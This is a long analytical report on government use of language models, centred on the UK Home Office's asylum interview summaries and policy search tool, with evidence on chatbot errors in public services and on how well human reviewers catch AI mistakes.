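Angela Lipps had bank records to show where she was. Most asylum seekers have no comparable evidence, because people fleeing a militia or secret police seldom bring documents. Their claims often depend on what they said in one long interview and whether an official believes it. In Britain, a language model now summarises that interview for the official. Parliamentary questions and freedom of information requests have produced more figures about this tool than are available for most similar tools.

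### Two tools for asylum officials

Asylum Case Summarisation turns the transcript of a finished interview into a short account of the claim. The Home Office designed it to help officials quickly understand a case or pick up one they have set aside. Asylum Policy Search works like a chatbot. An official asks about the treatment of a religious minority, for example, and the tool finds and summarises passages from the Home Office's notes on the countries people flee. Those notes already summarise other organisations' reports. According to Open Rights Group, both tools run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that no published government document names the model.

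Suppose a woman tells her asylum interviewer that militiamen came to her house in March and again after her brother's funeral, but the model's summary mentions only the March visit. When the official later reads about the second visit in a supporting letter, he may think she added it to strengthen her claim. He can settle the matter by checking the interview transcript. But if the policy search misses a passage about the militia controlling her district, he can't discover the omission from her file, and the same search could miss the passage for everyone else from that district.

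### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tried out both tools on real claims, comparing officials who had them with officials who did not.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
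| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Respondents who would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

The 23 minutes are a 32% saving, which implies that officials spent about 72 minutes reviewing a transcript without the tool and 49 with it. Policy search saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while the official was writing the decision. If both tools' estimates are accurate and the savings do not overlap, the tools would save about an hour per case.

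The officials logged their own times, which is weaker evidence than the time stamps from Manchester. Police officers there believed Draft One had made them faster, but the time stamps showed that it had not. The comparison groups make the self-logged times more reliable but don't remove the problem, since everyone knew who had the new tool. The Home Office also chose offices that were available to take part, and they may not be typical.

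Some widely quoted results come from very few people. Ministers and campaigners both cite the finding that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. If this comes from the same survey as the other opinions, it means six of the 26 people who replied. The 5% who lacked confidence in the policy search were two people out of 39. For 18% of queries, users of the policy search did not report that it had given them enough information and references.

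To find out whether the tools affected decisions, reviewers checked a sample from each group with Calibre, the Home Office's system for scoring casework. A similar share passed in both groups, and no decision in the summary pilot failed for a reason related to the tool. The evaluation does not include the number of decisions checked. Calibre is also an unreliable measure. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration calculated the 54% satisfactory rate from Calibre data, but the Home Office got 62% for the same period, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two figures. The reviewers could easily have missed a modest effect on decisions, good or bad.

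### The summaries that officials never saw

A technical specialist reviewed each summary for accuracy before any official in the pilot used it. The specialists found that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or missing information, and removed them. Those cases then went ahead as usual, without a summary.

The pilot therefore could not show what happens when an official uses a bad summary. In about 91 of every 100 pilot cases, the official had a summary that a specialist had approved, and in the other nine the official had none. In ordinary use, officials have a summary in all 100 cases, and if the tool performs as it did in the pilot, about nine of those summaries are faulty and carry no warning. The harm then depends on how many of the faulty summaries officials notice, which the pilot could not estimate because specialists had already removed them. If officials notice six of the nine, three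 faulty summaries in every 100 cases will go uncorrected, though not all of those will change the outcome.

Removing them was right for the claimants, whose cases were real. But the Home Office could have measured the effect safely by giving officials closed cases with known errors in the summaries and seeing which ones they caught. It could then have compared their decisions with those of officials who had only the transcript.

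The time saving has the same weakness. Officials got through a transcript 23 minutes faster, but that figure excludes the specialists' work. An official who checked every statement in a summary against 50 pages of interview could easily use up the time saved.

The pilot summaries were harder to check because they did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers left out references to keep the tool technically simple, and some officials told interviewers that the lack of references limited the time they saved. Only 42% of survey respondents thought the summary gave them the right amount of information. The Disclosure and Barring Service's tool, by contrast, cites a document for each point, so a caseworker who doubts a sentence knows which document to check.

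### Failures since the rollout

Policy search reached all asylum decision-makers in July 2025, and the summaries went live on 27 April 2026. Earlier that month, an MP asked the Home Office for its assessment of the tools' error rates. In his reply, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, the minister Alex Norris gave the 9% and 23% figures from the 2024 pilot.

In October 2026, Open Rights Group published newer figures from a six-month investigation with two MPs, Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Carla Denyer. Home Office specialists had checked 203 live summaries between April and July.

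| Result of the first review | Summaries | Share of the 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 139 | 68% |
| Failed | 45 | 22% |
| No published result | 19 | 9% |

Summaries that fail, or that a reviewer flags for another reason, go to a second review. The specialists reviewed 56 summaries this way and failed 30 of them, or 15% of the original 203. Adding this to the 22% that failed the first review would count many summaries twice, because both percentages describe the same sample. If all 45 first-round failures went forward, the other 11 must have been flagged summaries, which may explain part of the 19 with no published result. The 22% measures how often a specialist's first reading found a serious problem, and the 15% is the failure rate if the second review is treated as final.

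Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that Open Rights Group compares both rates with the pilot's 9% but acknowledges that it is unclear exactly how the specialists tested for failure. The Home Office had described part of the method in September. A summary fails if specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or below for consistency, which covers factual accuracy. The marking form has three other criteria, including relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. Illingworth found that a low relevance score alone cannot make a summary fail.

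That is a serious weakness in a test of summaries. In the example of the two militia visits, every sentence in the summary is true, so it could score well for consistency. A reviewer might still fail it as a poor guide to the case, but wouldn't be required to. In the pilot, missing information was reason enough to remove a summary. The live test is more lenient about omissions and possibly stricter about usefulness, so the rise from 9% to 22% doesn't show that the tool got worse, though it undermines any claim that the pilot's 9% describes the tool in use.

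Open Rights Group also reports that specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries. That is the same 203 summaries divided by an estimated 70,000, which is four times the average of 17,515 cases the Home Office handles each month. The Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. If only half of those cases had one, the share checked would be 0.6%.

If the specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, the first-review failure rate across all summaries is probably between 17% and 28%, whether there were 35,000 or 70,000, even though they checked only a small share. The small share matters for claimants because the check could catch faults only in the summaries it covered. If there were 70,000 summaries and the sample was typical, between 10,000 and 15,500 would have failed, and nearly all of those would have gone to officials unchecked.

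Officials can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Illingworth reasonably attributes the low number to under-reporting, which affects every voluntary channel. The Home Office therefore can't rely on staff complaints to find the failures its specialists miss.

No one has published the failed summaries, so their errors could range from a wrong date to a missing account of torture. There is no published case in which a court or inspector traced a wrong asylum decision to one of them. Claimants could hardly bring such a case, because nobody tells them about the summaries. They can correct the record of their interview but can't see the summary made from it.

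### The Home Office's defence

Ministers mainly reply that the tool cannot decide a claim and that officials must read all the evidence before deciding. Norris added that quality checks cover whether the official considered every document submitted. Alsherif and Deen object in *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) that officials don't have to check the AI's output against the source.

Both statements can be true. An official might form a view of the claim from the summary, then read the transcript with that view in mind, without comparing it with the summary line by line. The quality check Norris described wouldn't detect this. His successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that the check covers the evidence but not the summary.

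Illingworth argues that the government's case contradicts itself. Ministers promise that officials still read everything, but the 23 minutes they say the tool saves are minutes officials would otherwise spend reading the transcript. He concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That goes too far, because people read a long document faster when they already know its outline, and officials in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. But the Home Office has not shown how much of the saving comes from faster reading and how much from skipped pages. Skipping pages would remove the safeguard its defence depends on, which is that officials read everything.

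The defence of the policy search has weakened. In April Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing it, but in August Turley confirmed that the testing had stopped. Open Rights Group found no quality control for the text the tool generates, so there is no failure rate from live use to compare with the one for summaries.

The Home Office does not plan to commission an independent audit because, it says, the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". But officials already use them in real claims, and errors would be easiest to correct early. The tools are also missing from the government's public register of algorithms. The Home Office says their development began before registration became mandatory and that it is completing the records retrospectively. Open Rights Group wants both tools suspended, and a legal opinion it commissioned concluded that the Home Office's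 approach is probably unlawful.

It also questions whether the tools have made the system faster. It calculates that officials made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month from April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time between interview and decision rose by 29%. The promised savings aren't yet visible in these figures, though the tools didn't necessarily slow anyone down. The backlog had shrunk from about 98,000 cases at the end of 2023 to under 50,000 in November 2025, so there were fewer claims left to decide, and high staff turnover could also have reduced output.

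### The borders inspector's findings

The borders inspector, whose office is independent of the Home Office, has not examined the summaries in live use. The inspector's review of asylum casework ended in December 2025, four months before the summaries went live. The report devotes one paragraph to AI and makes no recommendation about it. It describes the policy search as varied in effectiveness and reliability.

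In a survey of 252 decision-makers in July 2025, 95 had used the policy search. Of the 138 who gave an opinion on the AI tools they had used, 72 agreed that the information was accurate and relevant, 21 disagreed and 45 were neutral. Fewer agreed that the tools had helped their productivity (55), and 38 disagreed.

The inspectors also found that officials had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in asylum interviews and decision letters. The Home Office does not permit Copilot for either purpose, and managers told the inspectors they had dealt with these cases. In the survey, 38 officials (15%) reported using AI tools other than the two official ones. The specialists' reviews don't cover such use, and its error rate is unknown.

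Official tools may be safer than a ban that drives people to unofficial ones. But the working conditions in these offices encourage people to use either kind quickly. In the same survey, 84% of decision-makers thought senior managers put quantity of work first, and 2% thought managers put quality first. More than three in four said the two-hour target for interviews was too short. An official who is behind on targets has a strong incentive to accept a plausible summary.

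### Advice about public services

An asylum official can check against the original transcript, but people who ask a chatbot about their entitlements may not know where to find the official answer, and nobody reviews the reply before they act on it.

The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested models including Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o on questions about public services. It compared their answers to more than 22,000 prompts, such as "How do I apply for universal credit?", with official government sources, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. Many answers were correct, but quality varied, especially on specialised or less common questions. The models attempted every question and rarely responded that they didn't know. They also gave long answers that buried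 important facts or went beyond what government websites contained.

One question concerned Guardian's Allowance, a payment for people bringing up a child whose parents have died. GPT OSS 20B, a smaller version of the model the Disclosure and Barring Service uses, answered that a carer qualifies only if the child has died. It also wrongly ruled out anyone who receives other benefits for the child. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answered that adding a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. Parents who agree can do this without going to court, so following the advice would cause them needless expense and worry.

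The Guardian's Allowance answer could do more damage, because it might persuade an eligible person not to apply. That person would lose more than £1,000 a year and have no refusal to appeal against, and government statistics would not record the error. If a chatbot wrongly encourages someone to apply, they lose an hour on a form and an official corrects the mistake. An advice service should therefore be more cautious about telling people they don't qualify than about suggesting they apply, and a single accuracy score can't show whether it is.

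Several of the models in this test were small or already old, and stronger ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But the institute found that smaller models often matched large commercial ones at lower cost. Its research director, Elena Simperl, advised governments against committing to long contracts for expensive models and called for more public testing. The British government had announced partnerships with Meta and Anthropic in January 2026 to build assistants that help people navigate public services.

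In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot for business owners, built with Microsoft's technology and meant to draw on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages. The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, tested it in March 2024. The chatbot answered that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, and that shops could refuse cash. All three are illegal in New York. Ten of the site's staff separately asked the voucher question, and all got the wrong answer.

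The voucher error was therefore not an isolated one, but The Markup chose its questions to probe for problems, so its findings do not give an overall error rate. The chatbot made these errors despite having official source material. Those most at risk were tenants and workers, while landlords and employers were the ones using the chatbot. A tenant could lose a flat because a landlord followed the advice, and a waiter whose employer took the tips would not know that the advice came from the city's website.

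Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged the errors but kept the chatbot online, arguing that technology has to be in real use before its makers can fix it. The city strengthened its warnings not to treat the answers as legal advice. Such a warning protects the city more than the user, since people consult an official chatbot because they don't know the rules. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced plans to shut the chatbot down, citing its cost and calling it practically unusable.

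### Benefit appeals and public spending

Fewer uses of language models are documented in benefit decisions than in asylum. In the clearest example, Nevada's employment department agreed in 2024 to pay Google about $1.4 million for a system to help with unemployment benefit appeals, Gizmodo reported that year. Under the plan, the model would use the hearing transcript to draft a recommendation on whether the person should receive benefits, and a human referee would review the draft before issuing a decision.

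Nevada's system goes further than the Home Office's tools because the model proposes an outcome. A referee who starts from a draft refusal has to find a reason to depart from it. A legal aid organisation in Nevada argued that the state would save the time it hoped for only if referees reviewed the drafts superficially, much as with police reports. Courts generally accept a referee's findings of fact, so a claimant might struggle to correct an invented fact that the referee missed. These objections concern the system's design. There appear to be no published error rates for it, so it would be wrong to count Nevada as a known failure.

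There is better evidence of actual mistakes in a different kind of decision, the cancellation of contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. An engineer on DOGE, the government's cost-cutting team, wrote a program that labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning that the department could do without them. He later warned against acting on its output. ProPublica obtained the code and its results and published them in June 2025.

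Much of the trouble came from the model's input. The program gave it only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, a few pages that often consist of standard terms. The program also asked whether the department's own staff could do the work, without giving the model the information to judge that. The model answered anyway, and it estimated that more than 1,000 contracts were worth $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Reviewers using a list sorted by these values would have started with the wrong contracts.

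The department said that its staff had reviewed the contracts before cancelling any. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used to develop cancer treatments. This doesn't prove that the model's label caused each cancellation, since the department was looking for cuts anyway. But the department used the labels to choose which contracts to consider cancelling, and the patients who might have benefited from the work had no part in the review.

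Two earlier benefit scandals did far more damage without any language model. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, took people's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and claimed benefits in the second half appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the claim. The government treated the apparent overpayment as a debt unless the person could disprove it, often with payslips several years old. It unlawfully raised about A$1.7 billion in debts against more than 400,000 people. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over childcare benefits, in many cases demanding the full amount back because of a small mistake or a missing document. A risk-scoring system that helped select families for checks treated foreign nationality as a sign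 of risk. Parents had to prove that they had done nothing wrong, often without knowing what the authority suspected. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. In both countries, weak inferences did so much harm because the people affected had to refute them. If the benefits office had to prove that Rosa Lima earns too much, it would discover that the sentence in her summary is false as soon as it requested a payslip. If the office can instead stop her payments until she disproves the sentence, she loses the money for her rent in the meantime.

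## How much human review catches

Rosa Lima would not have to disprove the false sentence about her earnings if her caseworker noticed the mistake first. Agencies usually answer concerns about errors by saying that a person makes the decision. The protection this gives depends on how many errors that person catches.

### What a reviewer needs

To correct an error, a reviewer needs the right source, enough time to consult it, enough knowledge to recognise the error and the freedom to overrule the tool. Shortfalls at each step compound. For example, if a caseworker checks half the statements in a summary, recognises 80% of the errors among them and corrects 90% of those, she corrects only 36% of all the errors (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9).

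A reviewer needs a different source to catch each of Lima's errors: the recording, the current rulebook or the prescription in her file. Reviewers may not check such sources even when they exist. Vagle (2026) notes in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* that it is unclear how much independent corroboration took place before Angela Lipps's extradition.

Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, as saying that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Fixing AI-drafted replies can also take up doctors' time, according to a study of 146,000 online conversations between patients and doctors. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes the study.

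Checking also becomes less rewarding as models improve. A caseworker who takes three minutes to check each statement finds an error about every half hour if one in ten is wrong, but only about every five hours if one in 100 is wrong. She may reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time, but each remaining error does just as much harm to the people it affects.

A reviewer's freedom to overrule the tool depends on her office. If she has to write a justification for departing from the tool's summary but not for accepting it, accepting it is easier.

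### Why omissions are harder to spot

A false statement at least gives the reviewer something to check. The caseworker could check ten statements about Lima in half an hour, at three minutes each. But she would have to read the file to discover that the summary leaves out the surgeon's letter, and its 140 pages would take her four hours and 40 minutes at two minutes a page.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. According to this research, the bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems that the tool did not flag.

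Omissions are also hard for software to detect. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. This suggests that a second model would not solve the problem, though it doesn't show how often people miss omissions.

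A fixed list of questions could help. If the caseworker has to answer "Is any treatment planned?" for every disability claim, she will notice when a summary doesn't mention treatment and know what to search for.

### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting errors in the material they review. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with each error, epocrates reports. Medical Economics adds that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error, yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

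The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, but a much larger share of doctors failed to fix the errors. Many must therefore have edited a draft and left the error in. An agency can't treat the number of edits its staff make as proof that they catch mistakes.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that most closely resembles work in a benefits office. It involved 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles who help people apply for food aid and other programmes. Each caseworker was given 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules for food aid. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

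Caseworkers with a chatbot got 70% of the questions right on average, compared with 49% for caseworkers alone. Even the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, raised the caseworkers' accuracy to 57%.

Wrong suggestions still did a lot of harm. The table covers the 35 questions for which the researchers had prepared both a right and a wrong suggestion. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how accurate the chatbot would have to be for its right suggestions to help as much as its wrong ones hurt.

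| Questions | Caseworkers right with no suggestion | With a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

A chatbot that is right 70% of the time would therefore help caseworkers with hard questions and make them worse at easy ones. A wrong suggestion does little harm on a hard question, because caseworkers would probably have got it wrong anyway. The 81% is a rough figure because it is based on only four easy questions.

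Experience made little difference to the results. The caseworkers couldn't tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones, since the correlation between a chatbot's accuracy and their estimate of it was only 0.04. They also rejected many correct suggestions. With chatbots that were right at least 96% of the time, the caseworkers got only 76% of the questions right, so their review added far more errors than it removed.

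How often the caseworkers agreed with the chatbot's suggestions did not depend significantly on its accuracy, and their rate of agreement stayed about the same throughout the test. But the test was only 45 questions in one sitting, so it can't show how caseworkers would respond after a year with a tool that is nearly always right.

The researchers asked these caseworkers not to use outside help, such as the rulebook or a search engine, so the experiment measures how well people recognise a wrong answer from their own knowledge. Caseworkers who can look up the rule should do better, but only if something prompts them to check.

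### Cognitive surrender

People may accept a wrong answer even when they could work out the right one. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of forming one's own. They distinguish this from using a calculator, where a person deliberately hands over one specific task.

The researchers tested the idea with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. In the first experiment, 359 people solved seven puzzles, and about two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

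People without the chatbot got 46% of the puzzles right. Those who could use it got 71% right when it was accurate and 32% when it was wrong. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

The 80% figure may overstate how easily the chatbot misled people, because those who consulted it may have been the ones who were stuck. The fall from 46% to 32% doesn't have this problem, since the researchers assigned people to the groups at random and counted everyone, including those who never opened the chatbot.

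A second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed the wrong answers they got from the chatbot about as often as the others did (72% against 75%), but they solved fewer puzzles overall. In a third experiment, some people earned money for right answers and were told after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they got from the chatbot, while the others rejected 20%. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of money and feedback. Feedback would be hard to reproduce in a benefits office, where a caseworker may learn of a mistake only if the claimant appeals.

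Vagle applies the term to policing and uses the Lipps case as an example. The comparison is plausible, but Shaw and Nave's participants were solving puzzles with little at stake, so we can't tell from their figures how often police officers accept a false match.

### Reading the draft first

A draft can also influence how a reviewer interprets the evidence. This is a form of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Suppose a doctor's letter describes Lima as "managing short distances". A caseworker who has just read in a draft summary that Lima can walk to the shop may take the letter as confirmation. Without the summary, she might have asked how short the distances are.

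The ACLU's worry that a draft can contaminate a police officer's memory has some experimental support. In *Reducing the Impact of AI-Generated Misinformation on Memory and Perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained false details, and then took memory tests. The false details impaired their memory of the incident and influenced how they perceived it, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

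The researchers also tested two safeguards: actively looking for errors in the report and watching the body-camera footage. They call these largely effective in their article but describe the protection as partial in their conference summary. The participants had only read about the incident, whereas an officer who was there may have a stronger memory of it.

Footage doesn't fully protect against a false report either. *Believing is Seeing* (Jones, Crozier and Strange, 2017) describes two experiments on how an officer's false account affects people's memory of body-camera footage. According to Discover, false reports can lead viewers to remember things the footage did not show. That strengthens the case for having officers write down what they remember before they see the draft.

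### Evidence that officials don't simply defer

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) looked for automation bias in the Netherlands and did not find it. In their first experiment, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and they were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert.

A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. People who review this way would let through the errors that fit their prejudices. A third experiment, with civil servants, again found no automation bias, but it did not find the selective pattern either. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal,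 which the researchers think had made officials more alert to discrimination.

These experiments tested whether people defer more to a machine than to a human expert. An official who trusts a machine's faulty summary only as much as a colleague's faulty note still passes on the error.

Police officers may be selective in a similar way. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023) tested Dutch officers with a realistic mock-up of a crime prediction system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Such officers might catch an error that surprises them but miss one that confirms their suspicions, as happened with the false claims about Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters.

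Some of the evidence for automation bias also comes from people with little reason to be careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested online workers on tasks they had no stake or expertise in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks like those in their own jobs. Three of the nine that found bias also tested experts on such tasks, and they found much weaker effects.

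The most relevant counterexample comes from Colorado, where Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that drafts follow-up questions for unemployment benefit claimants and their former employers (*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*). Eight adjudicators worked on real past claims, with and without the tool. They used only 22% of the AI drafts unchanged and almost never discarded one. Quality reviewers, who didn't know who or what had written each version, strongly preferred the edited drafts to the raw ones.

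The edits in Colorado therefore improved the drafts, which an edit count alone could not have shown. But the tool saved only four seconds on average, a difference that chance could explain, and the edited questions were no better than those the adjudicators wrote without it. The trial doesn't show how many false statements the adjudicators would have caught, because the researchers did not plant errors and a follow-up question can be unhelpful but is seldom false.

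The adjudicators may also have been unusually careful. Even without AI, reviewers preferred the adjudicators' questions to the ones originally sent in the same cases 56% of the time, and preferred the originals 26% of the time. The adjudicators were fairly experienced, had no backlog and knew they were in a trial. For the same reasons, everyday review is probably worse than review in an experiment.

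### Green's argument against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that people generally can't provide the oversight they require. The policies therefore make faulty tools look acceptable without fixing them. They also shift blame for errors from the agency and its supplier to frontline staff, who had little chance of catching them.

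Reviewers do sometimes catch errors. Green himself cites research by De-Arteaga and colleagues on an American child welfare hotline, where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores for some families. Call workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. They had other information about the family, which a caseworker with only a summary would lack. The Colorado trial is also evidence against a blanket claim that people can't oversee these tools.

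Another reply is that a tool can be worth having even if people review its output badly. The Los Angeles caseworkers missed many wrong suggestions but still gave better answers than they would have without the tool. That answers the objection that poor review makes a tool harmful, but not Green's objection about responsibility. An office that adopts the tool because it improves average accuracy should defend the tool for that reason and compensate the people it harms, without promising that caseworkers will catch the errors.

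Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the tool. He doesn't propose removing people from decisions. His requirements would slow adoption, and they depend on someone being willing to refuse approval. But the evidence he asks for is not unreasonable, and the Home Office's pilot of asylum summaries, for example, did not produce it.

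### Review designs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, so an agency can influence how well its staff check a model's output. Researchers have tested some ways of improving these checks more thoroughly than others.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to the research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*. An adjudicator can easily decide first when the recommendation is to grant or refuse. This is harder with a summary, because a caseworker who reads the whole file first no longer needs one. She could instead read the claimant's statement first and note which facts matter, then compare her notes with the summary.

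Links from each claim to its source make checking quicker. The same review found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link that opens the source at the relevant sentence should meet that condition, but a reference to a 50-page transcript may not. Gosciak and colleagues recommend exact quotations from policy documents, but the only evidence they cite is that citations increase trust. They are still studying whether citations make caseworkers more accurate. Links also can't reveal an omission or a transcription error.

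General warnings about a tool's limitations are easier to provide but less promising. Gosciak and colleagues found little evidence in earlier research that such warnings work, and caution that they could make caseworkers distrust correct answers as well as wrong ones.

Offices can use planted errors to measure how much reviewers catch in daily work, as well as in experiments. Suppose an office adds summaries of closed cases containing 50 planted errors to its caseworkers' normal work, and the caseworkers catch 20, or 40%. If they also correct 120 real errors in live cases over the same period, there were probably about 300 real errors, and the caseworkers missed about 180. Because 50 is a small number, the total could plausibly be from about 220 to 430. The estimate also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, so some of the planted errors should be omissions. The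 office could tell caseworkers straight away which errors they had missed, much like the feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. Nobody appears to have tested whether this keeps officials alert over months of work.

Fully re-checking a random sample of finished cases can find errors that the other methods miss. A second official decides each case from the original documents and recordings, without seeing the summary or the first decision. Differences between the two decisions point to omissions and transcription errors as well as false statements. American unemployment offices already have a basis for this, since federal and state teams review a random sample of eligibility decisions every quarter. The specialists who check asylum summaries grade only the summary, not the decision.

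Re-checking a sample of decisions protects only the people whose cases are in the sample, and the second official can be wrong too. To learn whether the caseworkers' review makes up for the tool's mistakes, the office would also have to re-check decisions made without the tool.

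## Technical ways to reduce errors

Re-checking finished decisions finds errors only after an official has acted on them. Developers and agencies can also try to prevent errors, or flag likely ones before a caseworker reads them. Each method addresses only some causes of error. For example, a model trained to express uncertainty might not have guessed about Rosa Lima's painkillers, but it could still have given the old earnings limit with confidence.

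### Better training data

Developers can filter out poor documents, remove duplicates, give reliable sources more weight, and record where each document came from. In the earlier example, 300 pages gave the old earnings limit and 12 gave the new one, so a calibrated model gave the old limit 96% of the time. If 280 of the 300 pages are copies of one leaflet, removing the duplicates leaves 21 old pages and 12 new ones, and the model gives the old limit 64% of the time. If three of the new pages are official and the developer counts official pages ten times, the new limit outweighs the old one by 39 to 21. But official pages from earlier years would get the same extra weight, so the developer also needs to know each page's date.

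Experiments on real web text often measure how well a model predicts text, not how often it states falsehoods. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a sample of unfiltered web text and on five filtered versions of it. The strictest filter, which also removed duplicates, kept only 2.1% of the text. With little computing power, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. With larger models and enough training, it gave better results than all five filtered versions. Larger models even benefited from extra documents whose words had been shuffled.

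In *TBDFiltering* (2026), by contrast, models trained on 172 billion chunks of filtered text did significantly better on eight tasks than models trained on the same amount of randomly chosen text. The two results are compatible. Filtering helps when a developer can only train on a fixed amount of text, but a strict filter removes too much when text is scarce and computing power isn't.

We can't infer much about the earnings limit from either result. Common filters check for things like language, repetition and resemblance to good writing, and a well-written page with last year's figure passes them all. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that false text could do harm if it looks just like good text, although they did not find large amounts of it on the web.

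Recording sources is more promising. In experiments with invented biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li found that labelling useful text undid much of the damage from junk. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tested a similar method on real web text, putting each document's web address at its start. This improved models of four sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion weights. Tests with scrambled addresses showed that the main benefit came from grouping documents by source, so the model didn't need to recognise a government address as official.

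Trying to correct a finished model by training it on new facts can increase its errors. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and others in which such training reduced hallucinations at first but later increased them. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) removes incorrect claims from the documents used for this training, and argues that a model's internal beliefs about what is true can help improve its accuracy.

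### Where retrieval fails

A benefits office can't change a supplier's training data, but it can use retrieval to find relevant documents, such as the current rulebook, and give them to the model. The search can still return the wrong document or an outdated one, and the model can misinterpret the text it is given.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three commercial legal research tools that work this way. Their makers had advertised them as avoiding hallucinations or giving "hallucination-free" citations. The researchers registered 202 questions in advance and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or its cited source did not support it.

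| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, out of all answers | 65% | 41% | 19% |
| Incomplete, out of all answers | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated, out of all answers | over 1 in 6 | about 1 in 3 | over 1 in 6 |
| Poor search, out of hallucinated answers | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable or overruled source, out of hallucinated answers | 38% | 23% | 34% |
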